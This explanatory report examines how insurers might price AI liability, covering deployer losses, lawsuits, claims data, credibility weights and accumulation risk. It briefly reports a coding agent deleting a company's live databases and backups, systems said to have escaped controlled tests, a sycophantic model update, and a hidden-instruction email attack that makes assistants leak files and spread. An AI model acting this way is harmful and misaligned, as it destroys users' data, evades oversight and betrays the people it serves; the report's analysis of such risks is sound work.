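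Contracts can move the loss back to the developer. *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* advises businesses that use AI to ask vendors where their training data came from and to seek an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the business if somebody sues it. An indemnity protects the business only if the developer has the money to pay and the business has met the conditions. A developer might refuse to pay if the user switched off a filter or asked for a copy of a famous photograph.

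Contracts can also make a deployer liable when it has copied nothing. An advertising agency may promise a client that its work is original, use AI to make it, and owe the client money when a photographer complains. Liability insurance often excludes obligations that a policyholder took on only by contract, so the agency could have to pay the client itself, with no help from its insurer or the AI developer. Legal 500's *AI Training Data, Copyright Risk And Commercial Liability* (2026) concludes that contracts are settling much of what the law has not yet settled.

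Deployers could also lose the tools they rely on. USA Today's publisher sued OpenAI on 8 October 2026 for more than $250 million and wants a court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. If the court did so, a business that had built its customer service on one of those models would need a replacement quickly. Its ordinary business interruption insurance might not cover the loss, because it usually requires physical damage to property.

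## Why companies that only use AI barely appear

Copyright suits provide little evidence about the risks of a company that only uses AI, and the rest of RAND's lawsuits add only a limited amount. Hinton describes the 150 suits over intellectual property and training as actions against developers, not negligence or product liability claims against deployers. Deployers could therefore be the main target of at most the other 99 suits, or 40% of the total. The real share is probably much smaller, because suits over a chatbot's answers, such as Garcia's, often name the company that built the chatbot.

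Deployers are also hard to find among the 713 incidents. A law firm that files invented citations is a deployer, but RAND's definition would put its mistake in the same category as a faked video of a politician. The database also relies on news reports, which makes deployers harder to find because large AI companies get more coverage than accountants or retailers.

This matters because far more companies use AI than build it, and those users buy most commercial insurance. Gallagher (2026), an insurance broker, surveyed more than 1,200 businesses around the world and found that 63% had AI in operation in at least part of the business, up from 45% in an earlier survey. Most of them are presumably deployers. Sellers wrote that such clients barely register in the data "yet", assuming that their losses are still to come. He may be right, but deployers may also have already had losses that they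 settled privately, never traced to AI, or reported under an ordinary line of insurance.

### Have deployers had few losses so far?

If losses are rare, insurers who ask about AI should find few claims. Law firms are a good test because they use AI heavily and their insurers have been asking about it for several years. EPIC Insurance Brokers & Consultants surveys claims executives at 13 insurers that sell professional liability (malpractice) cover to lawyers. Together, these insurers cover more than 80% of the Am Law 200, a ranking of the largest US law firms.

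In earlier editions of the EPIC survey, insurers said they were worried about AI but weren't seeing claims, according to *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026). In 2026, seven of the 13 insurers reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. The earlier answers suggest that losses really were few, at least among law firms.

The change came as more lawyers began using AI. Snape cites a separate survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI at work rose from 31% to 69% in a year. Malpractice claims also tend to arrive late, since a client may not notice a badly drafted contract until a deal goes wrong. Insurers have probably not yet heard about most of the mistakes lawyers made with AI in 2026.

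However, an insurer that went from one AI claim to two would be among the seven of 13, and EPIC's release doesn't give the number of AI claims or their cost. Sullivan (2026) says in *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* that the largest malpractice claims still come mainly from business deals. Nine of the 13 insurers had set aside more than $100 million for at least one claim in the past two years, and Sullivan doesn't link any of those claims to AI. EPIC sells insurance to law firms, so it benefits if they worry about malpractice.

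Law firms may also be a poor guide to other deployers, because their AI mistakes are unusually easy to recognise. When a brief cites a case that does not exist, the judge or opposing lawyer can look it up and find nothing, and most people now suspect a chatbot. By contrast, a wrong figure in an accountant's report looks the same whether a person or AI produced it.

### Losses that insurers record under other names

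In its report of 19 November 2026, Allianz Commercial places AI outside the top 20 causes of loss but argues that claims data understates it, which gives some support to both explanations. The report describes AI losses as "frequently underreported, difficult to quantify or attribute", according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Most insurers have no system for tracking them. A company may not know that AI contributed to a loss, because an employee may have used a public chatbot without permission or an AI feature inside ordinary office software.

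The table gives an example of each of Allianz's four types of AI loss. The last column is an inference from what each line of insurance usually covers.

| Type of loss | Example | Where an insurer would probably record it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A truck crash in which the victim says a driver-assist system missed a vehicle in its blind spot | Motor or product liability |
| AI-related | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about AI | D&O |
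| AI-accelerated | The deepfake fraud against Arup | Crime or cyber |
| AI-dependency | An outage at a retailer that ran its warehouses with AI | Cyber or business interruption |

Allianz handled the retailer's case itself. A cyber-related outage hit the platform where the company used AI for forecasting, stock control and warehouse operations. The distribution centres had to go back to paper, staff picked the wrong products and deliveries ran late. AI had not caused the outage, but Michael Daum, who leads Allianz Commercial's centre for AI claims, says dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. His view is debatable, because a retailer with conventional stock software would also have had to go back to paper. If insurers counted every such case as an AI loss, AI could rise in the rankings even if it caused no more harm than before.

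Allianz has set aside millions of euros for the claims it is tracking, according to the German version of its announcement, Allianz Suisse's *Gemeldete Schäden KI-Schäden spiegeln tatsächliches Risiko nicht wider*. Those claims are still open, so the final cost could be higher or lower. Allianz also forecasts that cases like these will cost the industry $100 million. IT-Online gives that figure as the total, while Hinton takes it to be the cost of each case.

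Allianz's earlier article, *AI Risk*, describes a large "grey area" of cyberattacks, business decisions and operational failures in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. Daum calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He could be right, but Allianz sells insurance, and outsiders can't check losses that nobody can link to AI. Allianz is building a framework to record the cause of each claim across all lines of insurance, which should eventually provide better evidence than Daum's estimate.

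Others in the industry describe the same filing practice. Leledakis, a specialist interviewed in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, says that most insurers do not publicly label such events as AI incidents, and that many quietly treat them as extensions of cyber, fraud and professional liability.

Gallagher's survey is the broadest evidence that deployers are already losing money. One in five of the insurance professionals surveyed said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year (Carrier Management, 2026). They said the lines most likely to be affected were cyber, product liability and employment practices liability, which covers claims by workers and job applicants, such as discrimination claims. None of these lines would obviously cover a copyright suit, which is RAND's largest category of litigation.

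The one-in-five figure is a share of insurance professionals, not of clients, so the share of clients with an AI loss could be much smaller. Suppose that 100 professionals each look after 50 clients, and that 20 of them had one client with an AI loss. That would be 20 losses among 5,000 clients, or 0.4%. Only the 20% in this example is real. The respondents also decided for themselves what counted as AI-related, and Gallagher, like EPIC, is a broker that earns money when clients buy cover.

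Insurance covered just over half of the losses in Gallagher's survey. The rest may have cost the clients a great deal, but would not appear in insurers' records of paid claims. For example, in April 2026 a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision) deleted PocketOS Software's live databases in nine seconds, and the company lost its backups too. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies are written for attacks by intruders, while this agent was using valid credentials, so an insurer might pay nothing. The loss is public because the founder chose to talk about it.

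Large losses are probably rare among companies that only use AI. A company that lost $50 million because of the AI it used would find it hard to hide that from its insurer, its shareholders and the press, and few such cases have come to light. Small losses are easier to miss. A shop that refunds a customer after a chatbot's mistake has no reason to tell anyone, and an insurer that pays a modest negligence claim has little reason to ask which software produced the bad advice.

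### Air Canada and other claims against deployers

The best-known claim against a deployer was very small. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and found the airline responsible for the information on its website, as Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

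An insurer would probably never see a claim like that. Commercial policies usually have a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, and C$812 would fall well below it. Moffatt had also turned down a C$200 voucher. If he had accepted it, there would have been no ruling, and presumably many customers in his position do accept. The tribunal's reasoning could still be expensive for a company whose chatbot gives the same wrong answer to ten thousand people.

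The case also falls outside RAND's set of lawsuits. It was Canadian, and the chatbot may not have used generative AI, because the conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

RAND covers only generative AI, so it probably leaves out most hiring suits too, and those suits don't always name the deployer. In Mobley v. Workday, the largest of them, the plaintiff sued the software supplier, not the employers who had rejected him. Suing the supplier makes sense for someone who has applied to many companies through one platform, because a single suit can cover them all.

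Other applicants sue the employer. In August 2025 Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in a federal court in Michigan, alleging that hiring software it had bought from iCIMS discriminated against Black applicants. Sirius XM is a deployer here, and it would naturally claim under employment practices liability insurance. The insurer would probably record the claim as race discrimination. Chugh's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* warns employers not to assume that handing hiring decisions to a vendor removes their own risk, because courts and regulators increasingly look at the outcome rather than the technical explanation for it.

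Shareholder suits are already a more regular source of AI claims. GigaCloud Technology runs an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods. Shareholders sued after a short seller questioned whether the company used the AI it had described to investors, and in January 2025 a federal court in New York let part of the case go ahead. They alleged that GigaCloud had overstated its use of AI, so their claim didn't depend on an AI system failing. D&O insurance is the obvious cover, though Haynes Boone's *AI Is Now Generating Securities Litigation* notes that cyber and errors and omissions policies may respond too.

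Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2023, 16 in 2025, and 22 by August 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 33, twice the 2025 total. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the earlier figures come from Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, and the latest comes from The D&O Diary, a blog, and the two sources may define these suits differently. Some of the defendants are AI developers, but these suits are still the clearest sign that a company can face a large AI claim without building a model.

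A case can be much simpler when the defendant built the system, as Wolf River Electric v. Google shows. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar panel installer suing under its registered name, LTL LED, is the "lighting business" in the defamation suit over Google's search summaries. It says it lost $24 million in sales in 2024 and wants $110 million in damages (Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*).

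Google made the model and published the summaries, so it can't blame a supplier. If a travel agency's chatbot had made the same statement about a rival, the agency could blame the developer, and the developer could reply that the agency had set up the chatbot badly. Rosanes reports that *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by a company that certifies and insures AI agents, predicts such disputes when agents cause harm. The agency's and developer's insurers might then argue over who should pay, and if they settled privately, there would be no public record of the cost.

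The two cases also differ in how much attention they attract. Wolf River's demand is more than 100,000 times what Air Canada had to pay. Anyone who judged AI liability by the suits in the news would conclude that it falls mainly on developers, even if customers filed small complaints against deployers every day.

### State laws that could produce the next claims

New laws could make deployers' losses more visible by giving people a clearer right to complain. RAND included enacted state laws in its study, although its summary does not name them. Chugh gives examples of the duties such laws create. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. Some states limit the use of automated systems to refuse insurance cover, and others restrict AI in mental health care when no human oversees it. A New York City law requires independent bias audits of certain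 automated hiring tools.

These duties fall on the business that uses the tool. An employer in New York City can buy its screening software from a reputable company and still break the law by using it without an audit. But a breach doesn't always lead to an insurance claim. The city enforces its audit rule with civil penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, and liability policies often exclude penalties.

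A law that lets applicants sue matters more to insurers. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and a rejected applicant can eventually take a complaint to court. The ban depends on the effect, so the applicant does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate.

Old laws can have the same result. California's 1967 wiretapping law allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Plaintiffs now use it against companies whose website chatbots let an outside supplier read or record conversations without the customer's consent. These suits are now common enough that Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks July 2026 Update* (2026) gives AI wiretapping its own chapter. A retailer that had 10,000 of these conversations with Californians could in theory face a demand for $50 million, even if the chatbot answered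 every question correctly. Judges disagree about whether the law applies to chatbots, so the likely cost is much harder to estimate than the maximum.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that several states are also considering bills that would make companies pay for financial losses caused by misleading answers from their customer service chatbots. The bills reject the argument, which Air Canada tried without success, that a chatbot is a separate legal entity. They would help a customer like Moffatt win more easily in the United States, but a customer who has lost a few hundred dollars would still have little reason to hire a lawyer. Insurers would have more reason to worry if a state let many customers with the same complaint sue together, or set a minimum payment for each wrong answer.

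## Whether these records can set a price

An insurer can price AI cover the same way as car cover, by multiplying the frequency of claims by their severity, or average cost, to get the expected loss per policy. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies against chatbot mistakes and receives 20 claims in a year, at an average cost of $150,000 (all invented figures). The frequency is 20 divided by 10,000, or 0.002 claims per policy. Multiplying that by $150,000 gives an expected loss of $300 per policy.

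The same 20 claims would mean an expected loss of $3,000 per policy if they had come from 1,000 companies, but only $3 if they had come from a million. An underwriter can't tell from the 713 incidents whether the expected loss is high or low, because nobody has counted the companies and people who used generative AI over the same period without an incident. The 713 incidents are also not a yearly total.

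Public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs either, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, to which Romanosky also contributed. Lawsuits often include a demand, but it may be many times what the defendant ends up paying. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026), which summarizes the study, gives the findings on misinformation and intellectual property as shares of a count, and an insurer can't turn either share into a frequency or a severity.

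Even a known average can mislead an insurer. Suppose that 19 of the 20 claims cost $5,000 each and one, over a death, cost $2,905,000. The average is still $150,000 and the expected loss is still $300. But in a year without the large claim, the insurer would pay out only $95,000 and might conclude that each policy costs it less than $10.

### An attempt to measure exposure

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and employs *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author, has tried to supply the missing measure of use. It wanted to track AI incidents relative to use, as road deaths are counted per mile driven. It built an index of incidents from the AI Incident Database, the Database of AI Litigation, and moderation figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as banned accounts. It compared this with an index of use based on numbers of users and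 messages, the amount of text that models process, and what businesses spend on them.

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level, while the usage index rose to 19.3 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. This rate also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two data series. In the simplest comparison, entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending on models grew 25-fold.

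This is useful evidence about the trend, but it doesn't give an insurer the frequency of incidents. The indices are equally consistent with a fall between 2023 and 2025 from one incident per thousand conversations to about one per five thousand, or from one per million to about one per five million. AIUC considers the data too noisy, and the period too short, for strong conclusions.

AIUC also suggests basing premiums partly on how much AI a customer uses, for example by counting the requests its software sends to a model. Some commercial motor insurers already collect driving data similarly. The insurer would then know its own customers' exposure and could charge heavy users more.

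### How much weight the counts would earn

With the missing exposure figures, an insurer would still have to decide how far to trust a frequency based on a few hundred claims, because the number of claims varies by chance from year to year. Actuaries call the weight they give to such a record its credibility.

Under the classical standard, an insurer needs enough claims for its observed frequency to fall within 5% of the true frequency 90% of the time. If claims arrive independently and at a steady rate, a count of *n* claims has a standard deviation of about √*n*, or 1/√*n* as a fraction of the count. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The insurer therefore needs 1.645/√*n* to equal 0.05, which makes *n* equal to (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

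An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims gives its own record partial weight under the square-root rule, *Z* = √(*n*/1,082), where *n* is the number of claims. It multiplies its own estimate by *Z* and another estimate by 1 − *Z*, then adds the two. The table applies the rule to RAND's counts as if every entry were an insurance claim.

| Record | Entries | Weight (*Z*) |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 713 | 0.81 |
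| Incidents other than misinformation and deepfakes | 114 | 0.32 |
| All lawsuits | 249 | 0.48 |
| Lawsuits over intellectual property and training | 150 | 0.37 |
| Other lawsuits | 99 | 0.30 |
| The invented chatbot insurer's claims | 20 | 0.14 |

The chatbot insurer would give its own $300 estimate a weight of only 0.14. If a consultant put the expected loss at $1,000, the combined estimate would be about $900, so the insurer would rely mostly on the consultant. At 20 claims a year, the insurer would need 54 years to reach 1,082 claims.

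The incidents get a fairly high weight of 0.81 only if all 713 are treated as claims of one kind. They include fakes of politicians, invented court citations and cryptocurrency scams, which would fall under different insurance lines or none. Dividing them into groups that an insurer could price separately lowers the weight of each group, as the table shows.

The rule also accounts only for chance, so it can't correct for journalists' tendency to report some harms and ignore others. Another 400 entries chosen in the same way would raise the weight to 1 without making the database any more representative.

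The standard of 1,082 claims applies only to frequency. An insurer that wants the same precision for total cost needs more claims, because claim sizes also vary. The usual formula multiplies 1,082 by one plus the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their mean. In the example with 19 small claims and one very large one, the insurer would need about 20,300 claims, which would take about a thousand years to collect at its present size.

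### Why past losses may be a poor guide

It can take years to learn what a lawsuit will cost. The settlement over the death of Megan Garcia's son came nearly two years after he died, and its terms are undisclosed. Insurers in older lines can allow for such delays. If injury claims from past years ended up costing twice what an insurer had paid after twelve months, the insurer can double the latest year's twelve-month figure to estimate the final cost. There are too few completed years of AI claims to calculate such a multiple.

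The law may also change before the claims close. According to Loughran and Jones, the judge in the Garcia case relied partly on an earlier decision in the social media litigation when she let the product claims proceed. That suggests insurers could learn something from claims against older technology companies, although Section 230 shielded those companies from many suits. Moody's, in a report cited by the Hindustan Times, doubts the law will help AI companies as much, because they contribute materially to the content. An insurer that based its AI prices on claims against web platforms could therefore charge too little.

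Legal doctrine changed in ways insurers did not expect, which helped bring parts of the US liability market close to collapse in the 1980s, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

Insurers also cannot wait for legislators and judges to settle the rules, because the best rule may depend on what insurance is available. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that liability rules and insurability need to be considered together. He warns that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, could hurt the victims it is meant to protect by making insurance much more expensive.

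AI systems are also doing different work. Most of the chatbots in early cases gave people false or harmful answers, while an agent can delete files, move money or place orders. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* reports that in the summer of 2026, systems from several leading developers escaped controlled tests and caused harm outside them. It notes that one such event could involve cyber, product liability and professional liability insurance together. Past claims in any one of those lines would give an incomplete idea of the cost.

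*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of task an agent can complete without help is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. The paper argues that the worst losses are growing, citing the progression from Air Canada's refund to Wolf River's defamation suit and the wrongful death cases. These are selected, prominent cases and don't measure a trend in severity. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

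Still, AI could plausibly be making fewer errors per use while its worst errors become more expensive. Old data would then overstate frequency and understate severity, and an insurer couldn't count on the two to cancel out.

### Berliner's nine criteria

Missing data doesn't automatically make a risk uninsurable. The Berliner framework's nine criteria also include whether the insurer could survive the worst loss, whether customers could afford the premium, and whether the law allows the cover. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*.

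| Criterion | What an insurable risk needs | Concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can bear the worst case | Failures in health care or finance could be catastrophic |
| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | Fines and widespread misinformation could be costly |
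| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Uses vary widely and data are scarce, though this should improve |
| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how companies manage them |
| Premiums | The price covers the costs and is affordable | Extra charges for uncertainty may deter small firms |
| Coverage limits | The maximum payment is enough for customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
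| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Insurance might support harmful or biased uses |
| Legality | The law permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Jia and colleagues are most worried about the maximum loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. Recording more incidents in a public database would mainly help insurers estimate how often losses occur. Even a complete list would help little with those three concerns unless it also recorded what each incident cost and what safeguards each company had in place.

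Jia and colleagues base their concern about the average loss more on judgement than on measurement. They acknowledge that there is little historical data from which to estimate it, and that their ratings are subjective. Many claims against deployers may be closer to Air Canada's C$812 than to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. Generative AI is probably too broad a category for a single rating, since it includes both training a large model and running a chatbot that answers questions about baggage.

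A survey of 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in six countries gives some support to the worry about information asymmetry. Businesses that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered severe failures wanted cover more. This could lead to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's potential customers have an expected loss of $100 and half have one of $500. A price based on the $300 average would look expensive to the safer half. If they all declined, the insurer would collect $300 from each remaining customer and expect to pay out $500. But the survey can't show how far this would happen, because heavy users might also have more reason to buy insurance at a fair price.

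Jia and colleagues think that traditional AI, built for narrow tasks such as prediction or classification, fits the criteria relatively well. RAND's counts exclude most of those systems, so they cover AI that is harder to insure.

In a 2026 paper, Eling separated AI risks that insurers could probably manage from those they could not, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The manageable risks include operational errors with a clear cause and limited cost, certain liability claims, and cyber incidents that AI helps to cause. Eling is more doubtful about failures that affect many organisations together, losses where responsibility is unclear, and extreme events with little history.

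Distinguishing between types of loss is more useful to insurers than judging generative AI as a whole. The Arup fraud had an identifiable cause and a known cost, so an insurer could cover similar frauds up to a limit. In the Bartz suit against Anthropic, the cost was unpredictable and no policy clearly applied.

Eling's analysis of the OECD's data also shows that some incident labels help little with pricing. Accountability problems appear in 95.5% of the incidents, so that label can't help an insurer tell one incident from another. Without data on companies that had no incident, it also can't show which companies are safer. The rate of physical harm is more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones, so oversight looks like a more promising basis for charging different prices. But the two groups may do different kinds of work, so supervision may not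 explain the whole gap.

### Pricing without a loss history

Some insurers already test a customer's AI system instead of relying on a loss history. Testers can give the system tasks like those it will do at work and count its failures. They can also attack it deliberately to find the worst thing it might do, which is called red teaming. Unlike a count of failures, red teaming gives some idea of the most serious possible loss. Munich Re bases the price of its aiSure cover on a model's error rate, according to Jia and colleagues.

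Tests can also distinguish between companies that otherwise look alike. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from different companies' models. The models were similar in ability and age, but the results differed greatly, apparently because the safeguards differed. An insurer could use such a result to charge one developer less than another, which it could not do using RAND's total of 150 lawsuits.

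A good test result leaves plenty of uncertainty, however. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot answers 1,000 test questions about refunds without a mistake. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a year would give about 3,000 wrong answers. The test wouldn't show how many of those would lead to a claim. The insurer would also need to repeat the test whenever the agency changed the model.

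Scenarios can help with losses that are too rare to appear in a test. An underwriter might imagine a coding agent that deletes a customer's databases, at a cost of $400,000. If this happened once in every 500 policy years, the expected loss would be $800 per policy. If it happened once in every 100, the expected loss would be $4,000. Writing the scenario down lets colleagues challenge the assumptions, but someone still has to estimate how often the loss would happen.

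That choice usually falls to experts, who have sometimes done well with little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put the rate at once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But the insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, and reactors are easier to count than AI systems and change more slowly. Even an estimate of the right order of magnitude can be several times too high or too low.

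Experts and business leaders may also worry about the wrong things. AI rose from tenth to second place in the 2026 Allianz Risk Barometer, according to IT-Online, although it is a minor part of Allianz Commercial's claims data. They may see a danger that has not yet led to many claims, or they may be reacting to the same news stories that fill the incident databases.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a formula for combining these sources. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure by three further factors, for the design of the AI system, the customer's industry and the chance of many losses at once. It then divides the result by one minus the profit margin. The formula has no separate term for expenses, which the insurer would also need to recover. Suppose the policy with an expected loss of $300 covers a bank's agent that can issue refunds without approval, and the underwriter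 sets the factors at 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1. With a 10% margin, the premium is $660. The three factors nearly double the expected loss, and underwriters would currently have to set all three largely by judgement.

Insurers could replace some of that judgement with facts if they shared claims data. Ten insurers with 20 chatbot claims each would have 200 together, raising the credibility weight from 0.14 to 0.43. Passing 1,082 claims in a single year would take 55 such insurers. Insurers would first need common definitions, which they now lack.

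Anaesthesia is a good precedent for using claims records to help prevent losses as well as price them. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong and develop safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted the practices received premium cuts of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the claims project was probably not the only cause.

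In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act allows insurers to pool claims data without breaking antitrust law. The main obstacle to pooling is that each insurer hopes its own data will give it an advantage. AIUC argues that this advantage will be brief with AI, because the data become outdated within months. Pooled data would also lose value as they aged, so insurers would have to update them quickly.

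### What cyber insurers did without data

According to Jia and colleagues, the first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, covered a narrow set of risks from online content or software and had very low limits. Insurers widened the cover as they gained experience. Jia and colleagues recommend that insurers approach generative AI in a similar way and offer limited products now rather than wait for perfect data.

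Abraham and Sharkey cite the $16.6 billion US cyber insurance market as a reason for optimism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the whole world's market at about $16 billion and calls it stunted. The two totals must use different years or definitions, but the disagreement over whether the market has succeeded is more important. Cyber insurance pays only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach, so a market can grow large while customers still bear most of the cost.

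Experience didn't fully protect cyber insurers either. Ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, more than two decades after the first cyber policies, and premiums rose sharply. Between the best and worst quarters of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. AIUC takes this as evidence that careful selection and security requirements work. They may, but any 20 insurers ranked by results would show a gap, and luck could explain some of it.

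AI insurers may find it harder than cyber insurers to inspect their customers. A cyber insurer can scan a company's internet-facing systems from outside, but a chatbot's errors may be visible only to the company and its users. However, companies may be more willing to share error rates than details of security weaknesses, which could help attackers.

The specialists also disagree about whether insurers can repeat the gradual approach. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that starting small and expanding as claims accumulate won't work for AI, because the systems will have changed by the time the data are ready. It recommends that insurers rely more on repeated tests. Eling still recommends narrow cover, conservative limits, scenarios and close examination of the customer's controls. The two approaches are compatible, since a low limit protects an insurer even if the insurer learns nothing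 from its first few years of claims.

If the invented chatbot policies had a limit of $100,000 per claim, for example, the insurer would still pay $95,000 for the 19 small claims, but only $100,000 towards the large one. Its expected loss would fall from $300 to $19.50 per policy, and it would no longer need to know whether the worst claim might cost $3 million or $30 million. The customer with the $2,905,000 claim would have to pay the remaining $2,805,000.

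## How one AI failure could cause many claims at once

Many claims can arrive together even when each one is limited. With 10,000 policies and a limit of $100,000 per claim, the chatbot insurer would expect to pay $195,000 a year. But if all its customers used the same model and one fault in that model hurt them all, the insurer could owe $1 billion. Insurers call it an accumulation loss when one cause brings many claims at once. RAND identifies five ways AI could cause such losses across lines of insurance.

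### What a shared cause does to an insurer's capital

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million, whether or not the losses have a common cause.

If the losses are independent, the number of claims has a variance of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 9.9. The standard deviation is about 3.1 claims, or $3.1 million, so most years would cost between $4 million and $16 million. If the firms instead depend on one model with a 1% chance of failing for all of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation is then $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or $99.5 million.

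The table adds a case in which a tenth of each firm's risk comes from the shared model. The last column gives the amount that losses would exceed in at most one year in 200.

| Source of the risk | Expected loss | Standard deviation | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own | $10 million | $3.1 million | $19 million |
| One-tenth shared | $10 million | $31 million | $18 million |
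| Fully shared | $10 million | $99.5 million | $1 billion |

An insurer holds capital to pay the claims that its premiums don't cover, and European regulators generally require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the firms pay $10 million in premiums, the insurer needs another $9 million when losses are independent and $990 million when the risk is fully shared. Customers pay for the return that investors want on that capital. At 8% a year (an invented rate), the return adds about $720 to the $10,000 expected loss on each policy when losses are independent, and more than $70,000 when the risk is fully shared. Few firms would pay over $80,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

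In the one-tenth case, the shared failure happens only once in 1,000 years, so a 1-in-200 test misses it. The insurer could pass the test with $8 million of capital and still be ruined by a $1 billion loss.

Insurers usually make their results steadier by selling more policies. Doubling the number of independent firms to 2,000 doubles expected losses but raises the standard deviation by only 41%. If the firms all rely on one shared model, the standard deviation doubles too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that diversification can fail entirely when a single loss is far larger than all the others.

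Past claims are little help, because an insurer with fully shared risk has an 82% chance of seeing no claims in 20 years. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which treats software subscriptions with capped AI use as a form of insurance, finds no historical data for estimating how strongly AI losses would be correlated. It suggests using cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model releases as substitutes.

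### How the losses could spread

RAND's mechanisms include universal attacks, dependence on common models, AI as a force multiplier, and legal shock, according to Hinton.

A universal attack exploits the same weakness in many AI systems. For example, an email might contain hidden instructions that make an AI assistant leak its user's files and forward the email to other people, whose assistants then do the same. Cyber insurance would be the obvious cover for the stolen data, and crime insurance might apply if the assistants also sent money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that researchers have demonstrated self-spreading attacks of this kind, but that none has caused a major loss. Researchers also found a flaw that could have exposed customer records through every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. The many scams in the incident database are different, because scammers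 have to deceive each victim separately.

Many companies depend on the same few AI providers, so a failure at one provider could cause many claims even without an attack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. If a provider goes offline, its customers may claim for lost business under cyber or business interruption policies. If its model keeps running but starts giving bad answers, the claims are more likely to fall under professional or general liability, and may take months to appear. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when it made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later because the model was reinforcing some users' delusions.

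Allianz's example of a retailer whose warehouses went back to paper more closely resembles an outage. The retailer's loss would have been an accumulation loss if the same platform had served hundreds of insured retailers. Many application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, which should limit the damage from an outage. A backup would help less against bad answers, because someone has to notice the problem before switching.

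Insurers also find it hard to know which customers share a model. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modelling company CyberCube, points out that an outside scan may reveal that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. A property insurer can limit the number of houses it covers on one stretch of coast. But an AI failure could hit customers across sectors and countries, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, so spreading policies around the world may not help.

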